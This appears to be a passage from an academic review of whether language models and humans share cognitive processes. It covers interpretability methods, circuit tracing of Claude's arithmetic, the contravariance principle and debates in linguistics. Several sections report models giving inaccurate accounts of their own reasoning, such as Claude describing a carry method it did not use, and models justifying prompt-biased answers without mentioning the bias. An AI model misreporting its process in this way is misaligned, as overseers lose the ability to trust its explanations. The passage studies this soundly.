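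An awkward format can make a mismatch much weaker evidence against a shared process. On the hard test in the earlier table of odds, a mismatch cut the odds of a shared process from 0.25 to 0.03, assuming that systems with a shared process match 90% of the time. If an awkward format lowers that rate to 50%, a mismatch multiplies the odds by 0.5 / 0.9, and they fall only to 0.14.

Researchers can also use competence to explain away every mismatch, a habit that Guest and Martin criticised. It is fairer to name in advance the limit blamed for the mismatch, then either remove it and see whether the mismatch disappears, or impose it on the other system and see whether the same mistakes appear.

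Researchers should set aside different limits depending on what they are studying. People's small capacity for holding words in mind makes it harder for a linguist to observe what they know about grammar. But a psychologist of memory wants to explain that capacity, so it is fair to count Centaur's recall of 256 digits as a mismatch.

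## Interventions inside models and their limits

Researchers who have a model's parameters can stop it partway through a calculation, change some of its activations and let it finish. If the answer changes, those activations helped to produce it. This is more direct evidence about the process than behaviour alone can provide, and nobody can intervene in a person's brain nearly as precisely.

### Reading information and using it

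Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort causal questions with a three-step ladder that comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Their example is a model that refuses harmful requests:

1. Association: do certain activations go along with refusal?
2. Intervention: does changing those activations change how often the model refuses?
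3. Counterfactual: for one particular request that the model answered, would changing them have made it refuse?

Evidence that activity inside a model predicts a behavior does not show that the activity causes it. Suppose an early layer detects violent words, and this detection both triggers a refusal and leaves a trace in a later layer. Activity in the later layer will predict refusals very well, but changing it will not affect them.

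Researchers usually look for associations with a probe, a small regression that predicts a property from the model's activations. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) gives an extreme example of a property that a probe can predict but the model does not seem to use. The study found that while a model explained an answer, its activations carried information about a cue it had received, with an R² above 0.9 on held-out data. Yet changing the activations along the directions that carried this information affected the explanation less than changing them along one that carried none. Representational similarity and brain scores have the same weakness, since they also measure what activations contain rather than what the model uses.

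### Removing a part

In an ablation, researchers switch off one component, often by setting its output to zero, and run the model again. If accuracy falls, the model needed that component for those prompts.

A component may contribute to a model's output even if removing it changes nothing. Suppose two components each detect that a subject is plural, and either is enough for the model to produce the right verb form. Removing either one alone has no effect, so researchers would have to remove both to see what they do. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats such redundancy as a central problem for causal methods, because large networks have many pathways that can compensate for one another.

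Setting a component's output to zero can lower a model's accuracy even if the component doesn't perform the computation being studied. Similarly, removing a radio's fuse stops the music, although the fuse has no part in producing the tune. The component may also rarely output zero in normal use, in which case later layers might fail because their input is unusual.

### Copying activity between runs

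Activation patching replaces a component's activity with activity from the same model on another prompt, so the values are at least ones that the component really produces:

1. Run the model on a base prompt and record its answer.
2. Run it on a second prompt that differs in one respect, and save the activity of one component.
3. Run the base prompt again with the saved activity in place of that component's own.
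4. Measure how much the answer has changed.

A common measure is the score the model gives the right answer minus the score it gives a wrong one. If patching lowers this difference from 4 on the base prompt to 1, the patch had an effect of 3.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used a similar swap on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The model answers Austin when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. It might have memorised that answer, or it might first work out that Dallas is in Texas. When the researchers suppressed the activity representing Texas and switched on activity representing California, which they had found with a prompt about Oakland, the model answered Sacramento. This would be hard to explain if the model only went straight from Dallas to Austin, although the researchers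 also found signs of such a shortcut working alongside the two-step route.

To find the activity for Texas, the researchers had trained a second, more readable model to imitate parts of the first. The second model has 30 million "features", many of which respond to a recognisable concept. The researchers drew a graph of how these features influenced one another on a given prompt, then tested the graph by intervening on the original model.

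### Adding 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues also traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. To see what each feature did, they recorded its activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They found two main paths. One estimated the size of the answer by adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 to get a sum near 92. The other used something like a memorised addition table to get the last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Together they give 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

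When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. The graph for this longer conversation contained the same features as before and showed no such procedure. Claude had given a correct answer and an explanation that a person might give, but the explanation did not describe how it got the answer. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to do sums separately.

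An intervention gives some support for the last-digit path. The feature for 6 plus 9 was also active when the model predicted the year in a citation of volume 36 of a journal. The first volume came out in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 plus 36. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 plus 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

The evidence that the model uses two paths is stronger than the evidence that it does not carry. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured a small fraction of the model's mechanisms, so they could have missed a carry. Other networks may add differently. *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024) describes a tiny network, trained for five-digit addition, that failed on sums such as 77,778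 + 22,222, in which a carry must pass through several columns.

It is also unclear how much Claude's method differs from the ones people use. The comparison above is with the pencil-and-paper procedure people learn, which may not be what they do in their heads. Someone might add 60 to 36 and take away 1, for example, or know before starting that the answer will be a bit under 100.

### Reasoning traces

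Claude explained its sum after giving the answer, so the explanation could not have helped produce that answer. A reasoning model's trace comes before the answer and becomes part of the input for it, so the trace can guide the answer but does not have to.

In a 2023 experiment by Miles Turpin and colleagues, every worked example in the prompt had A as its answer. Models then favoured A on new questions and wrote plausible reasoning for it, almost never mentioning the pattern. Shah and colleagues report similar failures in later work, where models justify answers they have already reached, leave out what decided the answer, or have information about the answer in their activations before they write any reasoning. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites similar findings from 2026 for models that do their intermediate reasoning in activations instead of words, where this hidden reasoning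 often did not cause the answers.

Researchers can test a reasoning trace by deleting a step, inserting a mistake or removing the reasoning altogether, and seeing whether the answer changes. Vankov and colleagues ran this kind of test on gpt-oss-120b and found that the model barely needed its reasoning on five of six tasks. The same model might depend on every line when solving a harder problem, so researchers have to establish faithfulness task by task.

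A reasoning trace that reads like a person thinking aloud is therefore another matching output, and it does not establish that the underlying process matches. A trace that misreports how the model reached its answer does not show that the process is inhuman either, because people also give sincere but mistaken accounts of their choices. The shoppers who chose among identical stockings, for example, praised the quality of the pair they picked.

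### Testing a whole algorithm

Swapping one feature shows that it matters, but to test whether a network follows a particular algorithm, researchers need to check that the network's parts affect one another as the algorithm's variables do. Causal abstraction is the theory behind such tests. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) presents it as a protection against "just-so stories", plausible explanations unrelated to a model's internal workings, and notes that researchers have applied it to neural networks, human brains and the weather.

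A test starts with a proposed algorithm and a map from each of its variables to a part of the network. Researchers then change a variable in the algorithm and the corresponding activity in the network, and compare the results. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these changes after which the network's answer matches the algorithm's.

Replacing activity inside a network can distinguish between algorithms that always give the same answers. For example, in a network with a part that adds last digits, researchers could replace that part's activity during 36 + 59 with its activity during 32 + 53. Both sums end in 5, but only 36 + 59 needs a carry.

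| Run | School method | Two-path method |
|---|---|---|
| 36 + 59, no change | 95 | 95 |
| 36 + 59, with the last-digit step from 32 + 53 | 85 | 95 |

In the school method, the last-digit step also determines whether to carry, so the swap removes the carry and the tens digit falls to 8. In the two-path method, the swap doesn't affect the estimate of about 92, so the answer remains 95. A wrong answer of 85 would therefore indicate a school-like process.

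*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that look inside models, includes a search for the variable that represents the carried one in two-digit addition. *MIB* hypothesises that language models use this variable, but allows that they may not contain it. Finding a feature that behaves like a carry does not settle whether they do. *Parasite Features* (2026) describes features that pass tests of causal abstraction through spurious pathways. It found them for a deliberately nonsensical grammar task and also for the carry, which had seemed a plausible part of how models add.

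### Many explanations of one network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether tests like these ever identify a single explanation. They used a network small enough to check nearly everything in it. It had two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each, and one output, and it computed "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one input is 1.

Several algorithms can compute even XOR, the function that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. One checks whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, then outputs 1 if only the first check succeeds. Another checks whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, then outputs 1 if either check succeeds.

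The researchers tried the two main strategies for explaining a network:

- They looked for circuits, which are parts of the network that do the whole job by themselves, and then worked out what each unit in the circuit might be computing. They found 85 perfect circuits with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each, or 45,543 explanations in all.
- They started with two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network where each might be running. They found 159 mappings with perfect interchange scores, and both algorithms had some.

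Many of these explanations differ only in where in the network an algorithm runs, which does not matter for a comparison with people. But when two different algorithms both get perfect scores, the test fails to show which one the network uses, which was its purpose.

In further experiments, as the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, at least up to four functions. Language models are both much larger and trained on far more tasks, so these results are hard to extrapolate to them. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in large models should show why. In a larger network that told handwritten 0s from 1s, they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last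 few layers alone.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network matches any algorithm if there is no limit on how complicated the map between them can be. This is because the map itself can perform the algorithm's steps. For example, if a layer still contains enough information to recover 36 and 59, a sufficiently powerful map can calculate the carry from them. Researchers could then attribute the carry to the network even if the network never computed it.

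Sutter and colleagues tested language models with random parameters on completing sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to", where the answer is Mary. The models could not do this task, but when the researchers used a flexible map to match them to an algorithm that solves it, the models scored 100% for implementing that algorithm.

### Replies

The simplest remedy is to allow only linear maps, which add up weighted activations and so can compute little themselves. This blocks the proof, but it assumes that networks store information linearly, and there is growing evidence that they do not always do so. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that non-linear methods were substantially better at locating variables in the *MIB* benchmark. These methods may have found variables that linear methods miss, or their maps may have done some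 of the computation themselves. Sutter and colleagues found that, as training went on, simpler maps were enough for a perfect score, which suggests a way to tell which is happening. The simplicity of the map needed may therefore be better evidence about the network than whether some map succeeds.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also recommends running the whole analysis on networks with random parameters. This guards against the kind of mistake shown in the 2009 demonstration that the title refers to, in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and a standard analysis found "responses" in its brain. If the trained network scores higher than all 20 random ones, the probability of that happening by luck is 1 in 21, or just under 5%. The check filters out findings that any network would produce, but two incompatible explanations of a trained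 network could both pass.

Preferring the simplest explanation is only a partial help, because many of the circuits Méloux and colleagues found were equally simple. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) attributes the problem to describing systems at the wrong level, with individual components treated as the variables of an explanation. One alternative it discusses is to keep only the information about the past that helps predict what the system will do next. Like Moore's smallest machine, this gives a unique answer but may leave out things the real system keeps track of.

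Other researchers doubt that an explanation needs to be unique. They argue that it is good enough if it lets engineers predict and control a model, just as physicists use two formulations of mechanics that describe the world differently but predict the same results. This is a fair argument for engineering, but we can't tell whether a model and a person share an algorithm until the evidence favours one algorithm over its rivals.

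The most useful response is to intervene in more ways. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that, as long as some explanation fits perfectly, adding tests can only shrink the set of explanations that pass. If several remain, researchers should report them all, and they may still have something in common. For example, if every remaining explanation of how a model adds includes an estimate of size, that step is well supported even though the rest of the process is not.

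### Everyday reasoning in people and models

Studdiford and Lupyan have made the most ambitious attempt to learn about people by intervening on models. Their earlier abstract, *Wrong for the Right Reason?* (2025), reported that language models sometimes answer questions about everyday situations correctly for the wrong reason, and sometimes make drastic mistakes that resemble people's. Their 2026 study, whose subtitle refers to "shared mechanisms", asks whether people and language models rely on abstract models of the world or on matching patterns.

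The researchers gave 142 people and 46 language models problems such as this: a painting is north of Ali, and Ali turns around. Is the painting now north or south of Ali? Turning around doesn't change the answer, so an abstract model of space should work equally well for a painting and a city. But on problems about compass directions, people were right 58% of the time for nearby objects and 64% for distant ones. On problems with "in front of" and "behind", they were right 67% of the time for nearby objects and 75% for distant ones. Models tended to show the same differences.

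The 433 problems fell into 11 categories, each in two formats. Across these 22 groups, people's average accuracy correlated at 0.89 with the scores of Google's gemma-4-12b. This figure is high, but it comes from averages over many problems and from the best-fitting of 46 models. On a later set of 96 problems that varied only the objects, the correlation with the same model was 0.40. The models that resembled people most were not the most capable. People answered 71% of the main problems correctly and gemma-4-12b 61%. DeepSeek-R1 reached 90% and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 87%, but their patterns of error were less human-like.

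A second group of 70 people later retried the problems they had got wrong. They often repeated their mistakes and wrote justifications for them, so the mistakes were not just lapses of attention.

Studdiford and Lupyan then looked inside the models at attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another. (The paper often calls them "neurons", although a head is much larger than a single unit.) They made two kinds of change to each problem and patched the resulting activity into one head at a time:

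- A change of structure, such as "north" to "south", which changes the right answer.
- A change of content, such as "painting" to "mountain", which does not.

Attention heads counted as structure-sensitive if they affected the answer more after a change of structure, and as content-sensitive if they affected it more after a change of content. The models had both kinds. Activity in the content-sensitive heads better predicted which problems people found hard.

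Finally, the researchers set groups of heads to zero. Removing even a few content-sensitive heads from gemma-4-12b sharply reduced its correlation with people, while removing structure-sensitive heads did less harm than removing heads at random. The pattern also held on average across the 15 models tested. Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that models resemble people because the models match patterns, and that people's everyday reasoning also relies heavily on pattern matching.

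### How far the experiment reaches

The claim about models is the better supported of the two, but removing content-sensitive heads also reduced accuracy more than the other removals did. These heads tend to be in earlier layers, so removing them may garble the information that later layers depend on. A badly damaged model would stop resembling people even if its content-sensitive heads had no special role in producing human-like mistakes. To rule this out, researchers could compare the effect of removing random heads from the same layers, chosen so that accuracy falls by the same amount.

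The weak effect of removing structure-sensitive heads is also ambiguous. The model may not use these heads much on these problems, or other heads may compensate when they are removed.

The claim about people rests on behavioural evidence. Studdiford and Lupyan say they cannot probe human representations directly. They intervened only on models, so extending the result to people means inferring a shared process from a matching output. The experiment does show that a system can produce this pattern of mistakes by relying on content, so pattern matching is a plausible explanation for people's mistakes.

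An abstract model of the world could also produce some of the pattern. In one problem, coffee is on the table and Ali turns on the stove, and people are asked whether the coffee gets warmer or colder. They chose "colder", the correct answer, 79% of the time. When the problem used stew instead of coffee, fewer than 1% did. Association could explain the difference, but readers may also assume that the stove is mentioned for a reason and that Ali means to heat the stew on it, which people do more often with stew than with coffee. Those readers are reasoning about causes and intentions, and have filled in a step that the problem left out. Repeating the question would not reveal this, because they would make the same assumption again.

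### Intervening on people

To test the human half of the claim, researchers would have to change people's brain activity. They cannot record the activity of someone reading about a mountain and insert it into the brain of someone reading about a painting, but they can alter brain activity in cruder ways.

One method is to occupy part of a person's mind with another task. In 2006 the psychologist Wim De Neys asked people to remember a pattern of dots while they judged arguments. The extra load made them worse at arguments whose logic conflicted with their beliefs, but not at arguments where logic and belief agreed. The same method could be used on Studdiford and Lupyan's problems. If people normally use an abstract model of space to limit the influence of their associations, a load should widen the gap between the painting and city problems. If they only match patterns, the gap should stay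 roughly the same. The result would need careful interpretation, because people under load also read less carefully, which could affect the two kinds of problem differently.

Brain stimulation targets a region of the brain instead of a task. A magnetic coil held against the scalp can briefly disrupt the tissue under it. In people who have been blind from an early age, scans show activity in the visual cortex when they read Braille. In 1997, Leonardo Cohen and colleagues stimulated that area and found that the readers made more mistakes, so the activity was contributing to reading. Researchers who study language models take the same step from association to intervention when they follow a probe with an ablation. But each magnetic pulse affects millions of neurons at once, mostly near the surface of the brain, and cannot set any of them to a chosen value.

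Brain injuries are coarser still, because nobody chooses where they fall, they often damage several regions, and the brain reorganises afterwards. But they can reveal divisions that don't show in healthy people's behaviour, and one case is directly relevant to how Claude adds. In 1991, Stanislas Dehaene and Laurent Cohen described a man with severe damage to the left side of the brain who could no longer do simple sums but could still judge the rough size of an answer. He could not tell that 2 + 2 = 5 was wrong, but he readily rejected 2 + 2 = 9.

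So people can also judge roughly how large a sum is without calculating it exactly. In that respect, Claude's two paths are closer to human arithmetic than a comparison with the school method suggests. But the patient's case does not show that healthy people combine an estimate with a last digit to reach 95, because they may do exact sums without using an estimate. Testing this would require an intervention like the swap in the table above, changing the last-digit step halfway through a person's calculation, and no existing method can do that.

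## When agreement is good evidence of a shared process

Nobody can yet swap one step of a person's calculation for another, so any claim that people and models share a process has to rest partly on agreement between their outputs. Some researchers, drawing on the study of vision, argue that agreement can support such a claim if the task is hard enough.

### Hard tasks have fewer solutions

During the 2010s, neuroscientists found that neural networks trained to name objects in photographs could predict activity in the visual cortex of monkeys and people. The networks' layers matched the visual areas in order, from early to late. The networks had learned only from labelled photographs, and the researchers used brain data only to fit the weighted sums that linked each layer to the recordings.

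Agreement is better evidence of a shared process when the task is hard. Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, explain this with the contravariance principle, which holds that harder tasks have fewer solutions, so any two systems that master one are more likely to resemble each other. Many different networks can tell two simple shapes apart on a plain grey background, but far fewer can recognise a thousand kinds of object in real photographs, from any angle and in any light.

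They define task A as harder than task B if every system that solves A can also solve B. If S(A) is the set of systems that solve A, then

S(A) ⊆ S(B),

so A cannot have more solutions than B. Cao and Yamins accept that this is a tautology. It also doesn't establish that the remaining solutions are alike, since a small set can still contain very different systems.

*Are Language Models Models?* (Resnik, 2026) gives the Fibonacci numbers as an exception to convergence. In this sequence (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on), each number after the first two is the sum of the two before it. An iterative program starts with the first two numbers and keeps adding the last two. A recursive program finds the 30th number by first finding the 29th and the 28th, each in the same way. Both return 832,040, but the iterative program needs 28 additions and a simple recursive one needs 832,039, because it repeatedly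 recalculates earlier numbers.

A harder version of the task, finding the 100th number, rules out the simple recursive program, which would take about 11,000 years at a billion additions per second. A recursive program that saves each result needs only 98 additions, the same as the iterative one. Neither of these two programs works out any number twice, but the recursive one starts from the 100th number and the iterative one starts from the beginning of the sequence. The harder task requires programs to avoid repeated work, but the rest of the algorithm can still differ.

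### Wings and fins

Convergent evolution follows the same pattern. Cao and Yamins point to fins, which evolved separately in several lineages and are alike in the ways that matter for swimming. Birds, bats and insects also evolved flight separately. Their wings all produce lift by pushing air downwards, but a bird's wing has feathers, a bat's is skin stretched between long fingers, and an insect's has no bones. Someone who knows only that an animal flies can infer that its wings produce lift, but not that they have feathers.

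Cao and Yamins also describe cases where we should not expect a model to resemble the brain. A task may have several good solutions, only one of which happened to evolve. For example, nearly all living things use the same genetic code, largely because they inherited it from a common ancestor, and other codes could probably have worked. If the way people understand sentences is partly an accident of this kind, a model could master language in another way. The similarity among people would not show that language requires their method.

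### Theorems about neural networks

Yamins and Nayebi (2026) formalized a version of the principle in *Contravariance Theory*. They call two networks weakly aligned at a layer if weighted sums of one network's activations, plus constants, reproduce the other's, which is close to what brain scores measure. The networks are strongly aligned if their individual units match, apart from differences in scale. For hard tasks, weak alignment at two successive layers implies strong alignment at the earlier one.

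The reason is that networks do more than compute weighted sums. Suppose one network has two units with activations x and y, while the other's units have x + y and x − y. The two are weakly aligned, since weighted sums of either pair give the other. Many networks then replace every negative value with 0. This puts bends in the first network's output where x = 0 and where y = 0, and in the second's where x + y = 0 and where x − y = 0. No weighted sum can move a bend, so if the next layer uses these units, the networks will no longer be aligned at that layer. Networks that stay aligned must therefore have had matching units already. If a task requires at least 60 of a layer's 100 units, at least 60% of the layer's units must match.

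Yamins and Nayebi also proved that when "minimal" networks (roughly, those without redundant units) align at a late layer, they align at the earlier layers too, except at parameter settings that a random draw would almost never produce. They conclude that convergence between artificial networks and brains is probably inevitable for minimal solutions to hard enough tasks.

The theorems assume much more than matching answers. The two networks' activity at the late layer has to correspond on every input in the task, whereas people and language models typically agree on some questions and disagree on others. Yamins and Nayebi leave open whether brains are minimal and whether learning avoids the exceptional settings. They suggest that evolution favours minimal brains because these use less energy, and that large language models use much of their capacity, since they keep improving as they grow.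 But useful capacity can still be redundant, since a backup component may make a model more reliable.

Some evidence from small networks fits the principle. Méloux and colleagues found tens of thousands of explanations for a network that computed "exclusive or", a very easy task, and fewer when a network had to compute several functions at once. Yamins and Nayebi cite a 2025 study of recurrent networks, which process their input one step at a time. In that study, harder tasks made the activity of separately trained networks more similar but their weights more different. We would expect this if difficulty constrains the computation more than it constrains the weights that carry it out.

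### From vision to language

Futrell and Mahowald (2026) apply the principle to language in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, the *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* article that Resnik's commentary responds to. They argue that sorting a list is easy enough to have many solutions, but that anything that uses language has to store words, handle new contexts and work quickly, all at once. They therefore expect brains and transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to have some things in common.

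Resnik replies that language is hard partly because, unlike object recognition, it consists of very different subproblems. This matters because each subproblem may be easy enough to have several solutions. In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, Futrell and Mahowald answer that psycholinguists have exaggerated these divisions, and that people process sounds, grammar and meaning in a more unified way.

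Yamins and Nayebi describe a comparison of several dozen open language models in which layers at the same relative depth represented texts in similar ways. But these models have similar architectures and learn from much of the same text, which could explain the similarity. Similarities between networks trained on images and networks trained on text are better evidence of independent convergence. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, proposed by Huh and colleagues in 2024, attributes them to the world that both kinds of data describe. Yamins and Nayebi note that this alignment is much lower than they expect between solutions to the same task.

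People and language models may not be solving the same task, either. The commentary *A promise of LLMs* points out that models learn from about 30 trillion words and people from roughly 100 million, and argues that this difference calls the principle into question. Learning from 100 million words is the harder task by Cao and Yamins's definition, because a learner that can do it could presumably also learn from 300,000 times as many. Models may therefore learn language in ways that no child could. Researchers can test this by training models on amounts of text closer to what a child hears.

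Models also have different goals from readers. A model that keeps improving at next-word prediction is solving a harder problem than the one readers solve, and its solution may stop resembling theirs. This would fit AlKhamissi and colleagues' finding that as models got better at predicting words, they eventually stopped getting better at predicting reading times.

### Harder experiments

Following this principle, Cao and Yamins recommend that experimenters avoid the simplest version of a task, because many different systems could solve it. Carvalho and Lampinen (2025), in *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science*, describe a case in which a larger task distinguished between three accounts of navigation. Suppose you regularly walk north across a campus to the music school, notice a café just off the path, and later want to go to the café.

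| Account | Speed of the choice | Can you find the café? |
|---|---|---|
| You stored where your usual routes lead | Fast | No |
| You plan the route when you need it | Slow | Yes |
| You rehearsed possible detours earlier and stored the results | Fast | Yes |

In small artificial worlds, planning takes so little time that it looks the same as using a stored route. In larger worlds, people chose quickly and also found nearby objects, as the third account predicts. A language model that matched people only in the small worlds would give little evidence about which of these processes it used.

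### Matches that nobody trained for

Cao and Yamins also borrow the "no-miracles" argument from the philosophy of science, which says it would be a miracle if a false theory kept making accurate predictions that were hard to get right. For example, if DNA had the shape that Watson and Crick proposed, X-ray photographs of it should show a particular pattern of spots that a very different molecule would be unlikely to produce. A match like this has a high likelihood ratio because it is probable under one hypothesis and improbable under its rivals.

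They argue that predictions of activity in the visual cortex are hard to get right in the same way, and support this with controls. Untrained networks, shallower networks and layers that corresponded to other brain areas all did worse than the right layer of a trained network. An idealised model that was given the correct category of every object also did worse. This last control is especially useful because it shows that the correct categories alone are not enough to predict the activity.

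The networks also made many of the same errors as people and monkeys, although their training rewarded only accuracy. Shared errors are better evidence of a shared process than shared correct answers, but the match was incomplete. Cao and Yamins acknowledge finer differences, and Geirhos and colleagues found that on line drawings, networks' errors were barely more consistent with people's than would be expected by chance.

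Unexpected matches on many tasks are persuasive when they are independent. Suppose a model shares five unrelated human errors, and a system with a different process would have a one-in-five chance of making each. The chance of all five is then 1 in 3,125. But now suppose there is also a 10% chance that the training text passed on the whole set. The overall probability of the match becomes

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (1/3,125) ≈ 0.10,

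which is about 300 times higher. Adding a sixth and seventh error would hardly lower it.

Language models can learn human mistakes from the text they are trained on, so their agreement with people is much weaker evidence of a shared process than it is for vision networks, which are trained on correct labels rather than on the mistakes people make when looking at the pictures. The evidence is stronger when the training text could not have supplied the match.

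Futrell and Mahowald describe an experiment in which Ahuja and colleagues controlled the text in this way. The researchers trained models on English-like sentences in which the subject was always next to the verb, such as "I saw the key to the cabinets". These sentences fit both the rule that a verb agrees with its subject and the rule that it agrees with the nearest noun before it. The models then chose between "The key to the cabinets is on the table" and "The key to the cabinets are on the table". They preferred "is", as English speakers do. They had never seen a subject separated from its verb, so copying cannot explain this preference. It is good evidence that the models learned something about sentence structure, though people might apply the same rule through different steps.

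Another strong kind of evidence is a prediction about people derived from a model's internal mechanism. In 2021, Yair Lakretz and colleagues found that a small recurrent network used a handful of specialised units to track whether a subject was singular or plural. This mechanism should fail on certain sentences in which one long dependency sits inside another. When the researchers tested people, the pattern of errors was very similar to the network's. However, on the hardest sentences, people did better than chance, while the network did worse than chance. The similar errors support a shared weakness in handling these sentences, but the difference on the hardest ones suggests that people have some resource the network lacked.

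### Impossible languages

A match is also less surprising if a model could have learned almost anything. Some linguists compare language models to epicycles, the circles on circles that Ptolemy used to predict the motions of the planets. With enough epicycles, an astronomer can fit nearly any path, so a good fit is weak evidence of what moves the planets.

Researchers test whether language models are this flexible by training them on "impossible" languages, with rules that no known human language has. Bowers and Mitchell (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, argue that models often learn such languages as easily as real ones, and that the ones that are harder for models to learn are just more complex or random. Futrell and Mahowald reply that in a 2024 study they co-authored, every impossible variant was harder to learn than English. They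 also cite a 2003 experiment in which people learned an impossible version of Italian about as quickly and accurately as the real language.

This last result makes the test less decisive, since people may not have the limits it is meant to detect. A fairer comparison would give people and models the same artificial languages and check whether the same ones are difficult for both. The languages would have to be equally complex, or the order of difficulty could come from complexity alone.

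### Aliens, sharks and dolphins

Resnik asks readers to imagine two aliens who arrive on Earth, absorb nearly everything ever written within a year, become brilliant conversationalists and let scientists examine their brains. He asks why anyone would expect to find the same mechanisms there as in people. The usual reason, which he calls the "argument from amazingness", is that a system that does something so human so well must work in a human way. Sharks and dolphins are a counterexample to this kind of reasoning, since both find prey, but sharks do it by sensing electric fields and dolphins by listening for echoes.

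Futrell and Mahowald reply that dolphin scientists would learn a great deal from sharks whose brains were easy to examine. The scientists could find out which parts of the dolphins' own method are necessary for catching prey, and whether a more abstract description covers both animals. The same is true of the aliens and of language models. Futrell and Mahowald also concede that convergence may be possible in theory but not happen in practice, and agree that researchers should state which level of explanation they mean.

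This is a good reason to study language models, but it does not justify inferring a shared process from matching behaviour. Sharks would be instructive even if they had almost nothing in common with dolphins. Resnik's main objection therefore still applies to claims about algorithms, although the exchange gives researchers a reason to look for more abstract similarities.

An abstract similarity is useful if it predicts something. If we know that two animals both follow a signal from their prey, we can predict that either will lose prey that gives off no signal it can detect. But to predict how each will respond to a plastic fish, which returns an echo but has no electric field of its own, we need to know which signal each animal uses.

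Futrell and Mahowald's best candidate for a shared process in language is cue-based retrieval. On this theory, a reader who reaches a verb searches memory for a word with the right features, such as a plural noun, and similar words interfere with the search. This explains why people sometimes accept "The key to the cabinets are on the table". Transformers also compare the current word with earlier ones to find relevant information. "Retrieval by matching features" could therefore describe both, and it predicts that similar nouns will cause errors in both. This description leaves out how each carries out the search, and people's memories of earlier words fade in a way that a model's input does not.

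Nair and Phillips (2026), in *Across the Levels of Analysis*, argue that explaining how people predict language requires more than the probabilities that machines estimate. A model can show that a word is improbable, and therefore probably slow to read, without showing what a reader does during the delay.

### Prediction without explanation

Someone who wants to know which of two leaflets will persuade more people may not care how a model makes its forecast. Namazova and colleagues would likewise accept a simulated participant regardless of how it makes its predictions. They compare it to AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins without modelling how they fold.

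Philosophers disagree about whether good results are enough to justify trusting a simulation. According to Flórez Sánchez (2025), in *LLM-based Simulations of Human Behavior in Psychological Research*, reliabilists accept an opaque simulation if its record shows that it is likely to work. Their opponents also want to know how it works, because a flawed procedure can give correct results.

Many uses of language models don't depend on a shared process. Resnik rejects language models as models of the mind but recommends them for estimating how predictable a word is or for generating plausible continuations of a sentence. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) describes successors to Centaur that learn from large social surveys and social media as well as experiments. It also describes GeCCo, a method in which a language model writes psychological theories as short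 computer programs. These programs predicted behaviour at least as well as Centaur and the best handmade models, and psychologists can read them.

Agreement can break down when conditions change. In *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*, Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick (2026) replaced amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, with substitutes chosen to be as disruptive as possible. Even with 40% of them replaced, AlphaFold 3 on average predicted the same overall shape for single-chain proteins. The researchers did not measure the real shapes of these altered proteins, so their results for 15 other proteins are stronger evidence. Earlier experiments had shown that certain mutations make these 15 proteins change shape, but AlphaFold 3 mostly predicted the original shape.

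Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, similarly altered the pockets in which proteins hold smaller molecules. They removed almost all the contacts that kept a molecule in place, filled the pocket with bulky amino acids or reversed the pocket's chemical properties. Across 285 complexes, AlphaFold 3 still placed the molecule in its original position in more than half of the cases it had predicted correctly before the changes.

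AlphaFold can be very accurate on natural proteins because similar sequences usually have similar shapes. That pattern does not hold for a deliberately damaged protein, and a system that relies on it has no way to detect the exception. *From Prediction to Understanding* (Serre and Pavlick, 2025) gives a simpler example, in which models trained on orbits generated with Newton's laws predicted the orbits accurately but failed on related physics problems. This suggests that the models had not learned the laws.

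Forecasts of human behaviour can fail in the same way. Someone who chose a post-trained model for its record on the one-off games that Shapira and colleagues studied would probably have chosen the wrong model for planning a long negotiation. Economists have known a version of this problem since at least 1976, when Robert Lucas argued that patterns in past behaviour may not hold under a new policy, because people adjust to it.

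A good record of predictions is therefore enough only while new cases resemble the old ones in relevant ways, and knowledge of the process helps to identify which ways are relevant. The harm from a wrong prediction depends on how researchers use the model. If they use it to pick three promising leaflets out of twenty and then test those three on people, they may waste some time or miss a better leaflet. If they use it in place of participants, nobody will notice the mistake until the leaflets go out.

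### What each claim needs

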